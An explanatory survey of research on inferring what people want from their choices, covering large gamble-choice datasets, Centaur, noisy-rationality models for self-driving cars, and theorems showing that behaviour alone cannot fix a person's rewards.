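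### Nearly ten thousand gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected human choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They fitted each model to about 9,000 of these pairs and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so. For the classic theories, they kept the theorists' structure, such as multiplying a subjective value by a weight, and used a neural network to find the best curves for it. They also trained a network with no built-in theory, which took in every number in both gambles and produced a probability.

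Expected utility theory with a learned curve agreed with the majority of participants in 81.41 per cent of problems. Prospect theory with learned curves reached 82.33 per cent, and the unconstrained network 84.81 per cent. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory. Expected utility theory matched the majority in 34 fewer problems per thousand than the network, a much smaller gap than the poor predictions of Milgram's students would suggest. Agreement with the majority is a crude measure, though, because a model that predicts 51 per cent counts as correct even when the true figure is 95. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on squared error, and on that measure the largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other one offered.

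They then built a readable model that does something similar. It contains two utility curves and two weighting curves, and small networks set the mix for each problem. This "mixture of theories" matched the majority's choice 84.15 per cent of the time and needed less data than the unconstrained network. When they adjusted it to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

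So a model can predict choices between gambles about as well as anything known and still have parts that look like wants. But this model has two utility curves that conflict. One weighs losses much more heavily than equal gains, and the other weighs them alike. In one problem, the model implies that Anna would mind losing £10 far more than she would enjoy winning it, and in another, that she would mind about as much as she would enjoy it. A helper who wanted to know how much Anna really minds losing £10 would have to decide which curve to believe, and the model's accuracy wouldn't help them choose.

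The model also has a special rule for pairs in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. It ignores the curves and predicts that a fixed proportion of people will choose the worse gamble. These pairs were among the problems where the unconstrained network improved most on the classic theories. Other researchers later found that participants in this online dataset split suspiciously evenly when one gamble was plainly better, and suspected that their decisions were unusually noisy. If they are right, part of the network's lead comes from predicting mistakes, like the misprints that Dennett's copy editor would want to remove, since hardly anybody wants the smaller prize.

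### Does theory still help a learned predictor?

The unconstrained network won only after training on thousands of problems. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which twenty teams submitted models that had only 210 problems to learn from and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The organisers expressed each model's error as the number of people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

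The winner, a learning algorithm, scored 23.7 people. Its inputs included the forecasts of a hand-written model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) and features built by hand from BEAST's psychological mechanisms. A model based largely on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry with no behavioural theory came sixteenth, with 15.2.

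BEAST assumes mainly that people favour the option with the higher expected value and avoid the one they will probably regret, and it adds four weaker tendencies. Unlike prospect theory, it doesn't assume that people understand and believe the odds they read. Plonsky and colleagues compared it with older theories on 48 of the new problems, all with stated odds, and used only the choices people made before seeing any results. They scored each theory alone, then gave its forecasts to a standard learning algorithm along with the numbers that define each gamble. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

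| Hand-written model | Alone | Inside a learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Decision by Sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Priority Heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

An error of 0.01 means that BEAST typically missed the true proportion by about 10 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours BEAST, because it had been fitted to a wider range of problems than the other models. Without noise, prospect theory predicts that everybody will choose the same option, and its error is seven times as large as with noise. Adding noise to allow for people's inconsistency improved the forecasts far more than refining the theory's curves is likely to.

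Learning helped every theory in the table, and it helped the worst ones most. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* says that "relatively generic machine learning models" outperformed psychological theories in the competition. This seems to give machine learning too much credit, because the winner's forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with those of the psychological model BEAST.

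Hand-written theory becomes less necessary as the data grow, but it can still help. On the set of nearly 10,000 problems, Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST beat every other model when the training samples were small, and that the unconstrained network overtook it when they were large. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin and colleagues (2019) trained networks first on artificial choices generated by a psychological theory and then on real ones. Even with over 240,000 human judgements on more than 13,000 problems, this pretraining reduced the networks' errors and made them quicker to train.

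All of these theories need gambles stated as payoffs and probabilities. A theory of how people weigh a 5 per cent chance of £300 is not much use for "a larger possible gain" until something has turned that phrase into a payoff and a probability. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies gambles described in words, where people might read that one option is consistent but can't bring any surprisingly high reward. It tests several ways of combining BEAST with language models, including first training them on 20,000 numerical gambles labelled with BEAST's predictions. Models without any behavioural theory predicted choices between gambles described in words better than models built on such theory.

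### Centaur

Language models can read such descriptions directly, and a single model can be trained to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) transcribed 160 psychological experiments into ordinary language. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as choosing between gambles, playing simulated slot machines, memorising things and learning categories. The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far. The training left the original model's parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of its size.

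They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Each model's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, averaged over choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the untrained Llama 0.58, and a collection of hand-written models, each made for its own kind of experiment, 0.56. The hand-written models therefore typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person made, and Centaur about 64 per cent. Centaur scored better than the hand-written model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

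Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in new situations. One was a game with three slot machines, when no game in the training data had three. Centaur scored 0.42 and the hand-written model 0.98, a much larger gap than on familiar experiments. Guessing at random among three machines scores about 1.10, so the hand-written model did little better than guessing. When they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the hand-written model 0.61, a slightly smaller gap than on familiar experiments. Centaur also did better than Llama on a test of logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately kept out of the training data.

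The preprint's title describes Centaur as "a foundation model of human cognition". The title in *Nature*, which heise online's *Study* gives as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, is more modest. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people make their choices and could probably be fitted to any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicts human players in simple economic games much better than artificial ones, with 64 per cent accuracy against 35. That doesn't answer the objection, since the same network might have predicted the artificial players well if it had been trained on them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

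Other critics suspected that Centaur predicted choices without using the descriptions of the experiments. Someone who has pressed the left button five times will probably press it again, and a model can learn this without any information about what the button does. Two groups reported in 2025 that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the list of past choices. If that held generally, there would be no reason to look for wants inside it.

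Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more thoroughly. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then replaced what participants had seen and the results they had got with generic placeholders, leaving the past choices in place. This removed about three quarters of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. So the models were using the prizes and pictures, and past choices alone couldn't account for their accuracy.

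They also found that size hardly matters when models predict new participants in old experiments. With enough adjustable parts, a model of 0.6 billion parameters did as well there as their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. But on 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model that had never trained on Psych-101. Nearly all of the other 11 were smaller than that model. Centaur's success with magic carpets and third slot machines therefore looks less general than it first seemed, because those tasks were close variants of games in its training data.

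Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice, but would use them to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment can be predicted at all, so that theorists know how much a readable theory could still improve. Researchers studying the board game 4-in-a-row used a network trained on 82.8 million moves in this way, and found systematic errors in a hand-written model of the players that they couldn't have seen from the moves alone. There is also some evidence that a readable theory can predict as well as these models. Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes psychological models as short programs, matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by people.

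### What a better score leaves open

In most of these experiments, nobody had to find out what the participant wanted, because the experimenter had set the goal. A person playing an imitation slot machine for points, for example, is trying to get points. The predictors learned how people pursue an assigned goal, including how they explore, forget and miscalculate. Milgram's subjects were also assigned a goal, but they had wants of their own that conflicted with it.

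Two accounts of what someone wants can lead to the same prediction, even where the only goal is money. When Anna accepted the bet, her curves gave a 5 per cent chance the weight of a 10 per cent chance. She may misjudge the odds and would refuse if she understood them, or she may understand them and enjoy an evening of hoping for £300. Prospect theory predicts that 55 per cent of people like her will accept in either case, and a network trained on ten million similar choices would only make that figure more exact. Someone helping Anna should explain the odds if they think she misjudges them, but let her enjoy the bet if they think she understands them.

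## The car driver: a model of noisy rationality written by hand

A robot car that shares a road with people has to infer what they want from how they drive. A driver in a hurry may speed up to stop the car from pulling in ahead of him, while one who wants a quiet journey will probably make room. The inference requires an assumption about how a person's driving depends on what he wants, and somebody has to write that assumption into the car's software.

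The simplest assumption is that the driver always does whatever gets him most of what he wants. Charlie Steiner uses seatbelts and lottery tickets to show why this is wrong. Suppose the driver never wears his seatbelt. If he is perfectly rational, going without it must be worth the extra risk of death to him, and a car designed to give him what he wants should switch off the seatbelt alarm. Suppose he also pays £2 for a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning £5 million. The ticket pays back 50p on average, so if every pound matters equally to him, he must get at least another £1.50 of value from owning it. Steiner adds that if people aren't doing all they can to ensure that humanity survives, such a model implies that they don't much mind whether it does.

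Any of these conclusions could be true of somebody. But a perfectly rational driver who knows the facts can't make mistakes, so the model has to treat everything he does as something he wants.

A model that assumes perfect rationality also can't explain inconsistency. Suppose the driver wears his seatbelt on 19 journeys out of 20, and the car can observe nothing different about the twentieth. A perfectly rational driver with even a slight preference either way would make the same choice every time, so the only remaining explanation is that he is exactly indifferent, which is absurd.

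### The formula

Noisy rationality allows for such lapses. In its usual form, the probability that a person chooses option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*b*R(*a*)) / Σ exp(*b*R(*a′*)).

R(*a*) is the reward of option *a*, a number for how much of what the person wants it brings. The function exp(*x*) is *e* raised to the power *x*. The sum runs over every option *a′* in the option set, meaning everything the model counts as open to the person, so the probabilities add up to one. The number *b* measures how reliably the person picks better options. At *b* = 0 he chooses at random, and as *b* grows he comes closer to always choosing the best. (Researchers often write β instead of *b*. The formula for accepting a gamble in the previous section is the same one with two options, one of them worth nothing.)

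To infer wants from behaviour, we run the formula backwards. Dividing the probability of one option by that of another removes the sum, which leaves

R(*a*) − R(*a′*) = ln(P(*a*) / P(*a′*)) / *b*.

With *b* = 1, the formula implies that a man who wears his seatbelt 19 times out of 20 prefers wearing it by ln 19 ≈ 2.94, and that the one journey without it was a mistake. The formula treats whatever a person does most often as what he wants most, so it can explain occasional mistakes but not the mistake of a man who never wears a seatbelt.

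Suppose that a driver who comes up behind a slow lorry overtakes it 9 times in 10. The odds are nine to one, and ln 9 is about 2.20. If the designers set *b* to 1, overtaking is worth 2.20 more to him than staying behind. If they set *b* to 3, overtaking is worth only 0.73 more. The same driving could come from a strong preference for overtaking and careless choices, or from a weak preference and careful choices.

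A wrong *b* often doesn't matter. If the car uses the same wrong *b* for everything the driver does, all the differences in reward shrink or grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong *b* doesn't change the ranking of all possible ways of behaving, if the rest of the formula is right and there is unlimited data.

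The choice of *b* does matter when the car has to weigh the driver's wants against something else. Suppose its designers give a short delay to its own passenger a weight of 1.5. With *b* = 1 the car should let the driver past, because 2.20 is more than 1.5, but with *b* = 3 it shouldn't, because 0.73 is less. Using a single *b* can also mislead the car if the driver is more reliable at some times than at others. Say he is alert in the morning, with a true *b* of 3, and overtakes 9 times in 10. In the evening he is tired, with a true *b* of 1, and overtakes 3 times in 4. The real differences in reward are 0.73 in the morning and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in the evening, so he is in more of a hurry to get home. A car that uses *b* = 1 all day would infer 2.20 and 1.10, and wrongly conclude that he is in more of a hurry in the morning.

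The choice of options can cause worse errors. Suppose the designers count overtaking briskly and overtaking gently as separate options, equally good and equally common. Each now has a probability of 45 per cent, against 10 per cent for staying behind, and with *b* = 1 the difference falls from 2.20 to ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50. If they distinguish ten equally good ways of overtaking, each has a probability of 9 per cent, and the formula implies that the driver slightly prefers staying behind the lorry to any of the ten. Changing *b* can't correct this, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the difference.

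Designers can also include options in a model that the person doesn't have. If a bend hides the road ahead from the driver but not from the car's sensors, the car may count overtaking as one of his options and infer that he likes being behind lorries. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, credit *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) with showing that a wrong option set is sometimes catastrophic.

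*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the formula from axioms about how an agent chooses. But the axioms allow any positive *b*, so designers still have to get its value from somewhere else.

### Features and horizons

Driving is a long series of small choices, and the value of each depends on what comes after it. Designers therefore usually replace R(*a*) with the total reward that a person can expect after choosing *a*, and they have to decide how far ahead he looks. If the driver stays behind the lorry because his exit is 30 seconds away, a model with a planning horizon of five seconds does not account for the exit, so it can explain his choice only as a preference for driving behind lorries.

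They also have to say what the reward can depend on. They usually list some *features* of a situation, such as speed or distance from other cars, and define the reward as a weighted sum of these features. The machine then learns the weights from behaviour.

The designers write the options, the features, *b* and the planning horizon by hand, and estimate only the weights from data. This makes the inference manageable, but a driver who cares about something the features leave out, such as the view, will seem to care about some combination of the features instead.

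Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects their work with economists' models of choice, they thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what the person does in each situation. The review also cites self-driving vehicles, for which engineers infer rewards from expert driving and use them in places the vehicle hasn't seen.

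### Merging ahead of a simulated driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) used simulated traffic to test how much this hand-written structure helps. A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes and a human driver somewhere behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to avoid hitting it. If it waits for him to pass, it loses time.

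The human driver was a program that planned five steps ahead and chose the steering and acceleration that scored best on five features: distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, gentle use of the controls, and staying on the road. It always took the best plan it found, so the only noise in the experiment was in the learning.

One version of the robot used an agential model of this driver. The model was given the five features and the right planning method, and had to learn only the weights. Another version used a neural network that learned to predict the driver's movements from the recent history of both cars and the robot's own plan. Swamy and colleagues trained both versions, first on recordings of the human driving alone, then on recordings of him driving near a robot that kept to a steady speed.

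The agential robot merged in front of the human before it had any data on how he reacted to other cars. Its model assumed that he wanted to avoid collisions, which implied that he would brake. The network was trained on recordings of him driving with nobody to react to, so it predicted that the robot's actions would hardly affect him, and the robot using it let him go by. Adding the recordings of the steady robot didn't change this. Nor did letting the robot gather data from its own driving, because it never tried to merge and so never recorded him giving way. The network matched the agential model only when Swamy and colleagues trained it on recordings of a robot that already had the best plan, and it then needed about ten times as much data. A method that learned to drive without predicting the human at all needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

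That test favored the agential model, because its designers had also written the driver. Swamy and colleagues therefore altered the driver in eight ways without changing the model's assumptions. One altered driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one stopped whenever another car came close behind him. With little data, the agential robot still did better than the network against every altered driver. With more data, the network matched the agential robot in most cases but never did better.

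It never did because a mistake in the agential model happened to cancel out a weakness in the robot's planning. One of the altered drivers was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot. The model wrongly predicted that he would slow down a good deal, so the robot cut in, which earned more over the whole drive. With a correct prediction, the robot would have held back, because it planned only a short way ahead and cutting in looked bad over that distance. Swamy and colleagues expect that elsewhere a network with enough of the right data would usually win.

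They also tested models trained on the original driver against the altered ones, and the agential model generally did better here too. Some of the altered drivers were slower than the original, though, which made merging easier. The choice of task also matters. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver to get him to move over, and almost any prediction led to the right plan.

All these scores measure the robot's own reward. They are good evidence that a few hand-written assumptions about people can replace a lot of data when a robot has to predict reactions it has never seen. But the robot scored well against the aggressive driver even though its model of what he wanted was wrong, so a high score is poor evidence that the model had the driver's goals right. A car that had to help him would have needed a model that included his wish to stay in front.

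The agential model also needs more computation, because the robot has to work out the human's best reply to every plan it considers. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), a simulated robot car switches between such a model and two that need less computation as it drives.

### Learning the mistakes from data

People often err in the same direction each time, and a model that treats mistakes as random noise describes such errors badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model with only noise gives no way to determine whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong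 bias could be worse. If the designers assume that she overvalues immediate rewards, the machine may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

Designers who know which mistake people make can write it into the model, as others have done for false beliefs and weak will. Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the mistakes instead. They divided behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions, and used a neural network for the planner. This can't work without further assumptions, because for any reward there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. They therefore tried two extra assumptions. In one version, the machine was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples and learned the planner from those. In the other, it was given no rewards, but its planner was first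 trained to imitate a perfect agent, and the machine then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

The people were again simulated by programs, which moved around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some programs planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a smaller reward nearby. Each kind also had a version with random noise, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. They also tested how often each method predicted a program's next move when the walls had changed. All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns of figures are for the perfect planner, and the last is the average over all twelve programs.

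| Method | Reward collected | Moves predicted | Reward collected, all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hand-written planner | 98.1 | 25.7 | 71.9 |
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87.3 | 61.3 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 73.9 | 59.8 | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 | 89.5 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a perfect start | 88.5 | 63.6 | 86.4 |
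| Planner and rewards learned together, from a random start | 2.6 | 72.4 | 2.6 |

The last row clearly illustrates Steiner's worry about training for prediction. The method that predicted the most moves found almost worthless rewards, and the one that predicted the fewest found the best. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, so even a perfect model of the demonstrator will mispredict many of them. A random start fails because the best behavior for one set of rewards is also the worst behavior for the opposite set, and the data don't distinguish the two. Starting from a perfect planner amounts to assuming that people are at least trying to get what they want.

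Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped, but that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network, which plans only approximately. That is true for the demonstrator in the first column, which plans perfectly, but not for the full set of twelve. The exact planner collected on average 96 per cent of the reward for the six demonstrators without random noise, but only 48 per cent for the six with it. The planner learned from known rewards collected 87 and 92 per cent respectively. Real drivers are noisy, so the case for the exact planner is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

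*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this approach by training a system to infer rewards from many kinds of imperfect behaviour. Its guarantees depend on training examples from people who make the same sorts of mistakes as the people the system will later observe. Someone also has to supply the correct rewards for those examples, which for real drivers means already knowing what some of them want.

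A known mistake can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so his caution doesn't show which reward he prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one he likes more. Similarly, a machine can learn more about a driver's hurry if he overtakes on a blind bend when he is late than if he never overtakes there, but only if it knows that he is overoptimistic.

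A hand-written model may also make an unbiased person look biased. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulates an ideal learner, who updates his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and fits a common psychological model of learning to his choices. He appears biased towards good news and towards whatever he already believes, because the model assumes that people learn at a constant rate, while he learns less from each new result as he becomes more certain.

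### How much harm a small error does

No model of people will ever be exactly right, so designers want to know whether a nearly right model is enough to infer roughly what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that it may not be. When actions can vary continuously, as steering does, they can take any set of recordings and construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose rewards the machine infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only at the exact recorded actions, as if a driver especially liked the exact steering angles that the car happened to observe. Hong and colleagues reasonably think that such people are unlikely to exist.

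They also prove a more hopeful result, which needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as an option's reward rises, a person who has started to choose some other option less often must not go back to choosing it more. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence.

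The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from what the person does, and is zero when the two match. The constant *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

The limit can still be very high. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues give a formula that bounds the divergence. Suppose that the model's driver values a reward one step later at 95 per cent of its present value and the real driver at 90 per cent, that there are five possible actions, and that no single reward is larger than 1. The divergence is then at most

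2 × 5 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 100.

This bound rules out almost nothing, because a model that assigned a probability of one in a million to something the driver always does would have a divergence of only about 14.

Their experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In grids, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the bias. Hong and colleagues then collected flights by ten real people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. They then tried to infer the pad's position using a series of models, from a nearly perfect pilot to the network itself. The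 error shrank as the models came closer to the network, with no sudden failures. But the pad's position was the only unknown, and it was a single number, so there was little room for the strange rewards that cause trouble.

Skalse and Abate reach much more pessimistic conclusions in their two papers, which examine what designers can guarantee for every possible reward. In the 2022 paper, they find that a model of perfect rationality tolerates no error at all, while a model of noisy rationality tolerates some. If the machine only has to find out what would be best for the person, it is enough that he chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if his choices don't follow the formula. The man who never wears a seatbelt fails this condition, assuming he would really be better off with one. If the machine also has to rank all the worse possibilities correctly, the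 only error it can tolerate is a wrong *b*.

Both papers find that errors about how much people discount the future are dangerous. Suppose a car assumes that the driver values a reward one step later at 96 per cent of its present value, and it considers the strange hypothesis that he gets 960 points for moving into the left lane and loses 1,000 for moving back one step later. A driver with that discount rate would gain 960 − 0.96 × 1,000 = 0 from the manoeuvre, so he would behave just like a driver who didn't care about lanes. Nothing in his behaviour would count against the hypothesis. But if his true figure is 95 per cent, the same rewards make each trip into the left lane worth 960 − 950 = 10 points to him, and a car that accepted them would conclude that he likes changing lanes.

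A smaller error about discounting doesn't remove the problem, because larger imaginary rewards produce larger false wants. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all behaviour the same way. They prove that however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, designers can't guarantee a distance of less than 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common. The same is true of small errors about how actions affect the world, but a wrong *b* is still harmless.

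The 2024 paper also criticises how Hong and colleagues measure error. They compare the numbers that define two rewards, but multiplying every reward by ten changes those numbers a lot without changing what the person wants. Two tiny rewards can also be very close in value and still rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

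In practice, the hand-written features probably determine which of these pictures is closer to the truth. A car whose features are speed, distance and lane position can't represent a reward of 960 points for entering a lane and minus 1,000 for leaving it, so it can't make that mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must then be among those that remain. A short list of features protects against absurd wants, but it may leave out something that people really care about.

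*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee of this limited kind. If the demonstrator acts, with noise, on a reward close to the true one, the reward the machine learns works in new settings about as well as the demonstrator does. This covers a person who is slightly wrong about the goal, or noisier than the machine assumes, but not one who never makes a random error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume that their way of acting stays fixed, which isn't true of a learner driver.

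### Where *b* comes from

Designers who want to infer a range of plausible rewards still usually have to choose *b* themselves, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its experiments try several values of *b* on simulated people whose behavior runs from nearly random to nearly perfect. Slightly underestimating how rational a person is seems to do less harm than overestimating it. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that the choice of *b* is harmless, which assumes unlimited data. With only a few recordings, a car whose model treats a driver's mistakes as very rare will infer too much from a single swerve.

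Other recent work lets *b* vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) models people comparing pairs of answers from a language model. It lowers *b* where a known bias is likely to distort their judgement, so those choices count as weaker evidence of what they want. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. The method uses a separate *b* for each feature in each question, on the assumption that people attend to some differences and ignore others. Both methods are more realistic than using a single number, but someone has to specify beforehand when people are biased or what they notice.

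We can sometimes measure *b* by attaching payments of known size to the options, as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does. Suppose somebody offers the driver £1 each time he stays behind the lorry, and he then overtakes 3 times in 4 instead of 9 in 10. The log odds of overtaking fall from ln 9 (about 2.20) to ln 3 (about 1.10), a drop of about 1.10. If we measure rewards in pounds, *b* is therefore about 1.10, and overtaking is worth 2.20 / 1.10 = £2 to him. The car can now compare his hurry with its passenger's, as long as a pound means much the same to both. But the calculation would still give £2 if he overtook only because he wrongly believed it would save him ten minutes.

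## Same behaviour, different wants: why common sense must add something to the data

Suppose a driver overtakes every slow lorry he meets. The obvious explanation is that he wants to get past. He might also want to stay behind, but be so bad at getting what he wants that he always does the opposite. Or he might overtake purely by reflex and not care where he ends up.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can settle this by watching him. Like Shah and colleagues, they divide behaviour into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into actions. A planner and a reward fit the driver if *p*(R) is what he does. At least three pairs fit this one:

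| Planner | Reward for overtaking | Reward for staying behind | What he does | What a helpful car should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Overtakes | Let him past |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Overtakes | Keep him behind the lorry |
| Ignores reward: always overtakes | 0 | 0 | Overtakes | Either |

An anti-rational reading of behaviour is always possible. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward R as −R, so −*p*(R) = *p*(−R). Then −*p*(−R) = *p*(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

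The planner that ignores reward causes even more trouble, because we can replace the zeros in its row with any numbers without changing the behaviour. The driver might want to turn round and go home, for example, and still overtake lorries. This is enough to prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour.

More data wouldn't help. If we already knew that the driver was rational, we could learn more about his wants by watching him in other kinds of traffic. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict correctly what he would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly, we would have the same three readings of each person.

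The car has no safe option either. Suppose that the right response to the driver is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If he wants to stay behind, a car that always lets him past gets −1 when it could have got 1, a loss of 2. A car that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so its expected loss is 1 whatever he wants. That is half the largest possible loss, and no rule can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had proved it for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal.

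### Why simplicity doesn't help

If we assume nothing about how a driver's wants affect his driving, of course we can't infer what he wants from his driving. Scientists often face similar problems and deal with them by preferring simple explanations, and the explanation that a driver always does the opposite of what he wants seems needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to work out what somebody wants from his behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They call a planner-reward pair "reasonable" if it matches human judgements about what somebody wants and where he goes wrong. Stated informally, their theorem is that for any reasonable pair there are absurd pairs that are simpler and fit the same behaviour. There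 is also a pair with exactly the opposite reward that is about as complex as the reasonable one.

Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the driver's behaviour takes a program of a million bits. Running that planner on that reward produces everything the driver does, so a slightly longer program can compute his behaviour, define a planner that repeats it whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero everywhere. If these additions take 200 bits, the absurd pair takes at most 1,000,200. No pair that fits takes less than a million, so the absurd pair is among the simplest that fit.

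The same trick gives a perfectly rational driver who wants only to do exactly what he does. His reward is 1 for whatever action he would take in each situation and 0 for everything else. You get the opposite of a reasonable pair by putting a minus sign in front of its planner and another in front of its reward, which makes the program only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible. They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and they give informal arguments for this. A reasonable pair has to include the size of each of a person's biases. It has to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about rationality also vary. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer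 to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So anyone who writes down a reasonable pair has to make many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

These are good reasons to think that a reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. Suppose that brains represent wants separately from the machinery that acts on them, and that this machinery makes characteristic errors. Then the shortest program for somebody's behaviour might have the same two parts, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair because they would have to contain it. In the paper's NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer objected that the submitted version hadn't justified its key assumption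 about complexity, but later found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

"About as complex" is also vague. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the opposite reading starts out about a thousand times less likely than the reasonable one. But that ratio depends on the programming language. In a language where penalties are as easy to write as rewards, and the worst option is as easy to pick out as the best, the difference could disappear. You could also invent a language in which any pair you like takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can briefly express changes like adding a minus sign, and they admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

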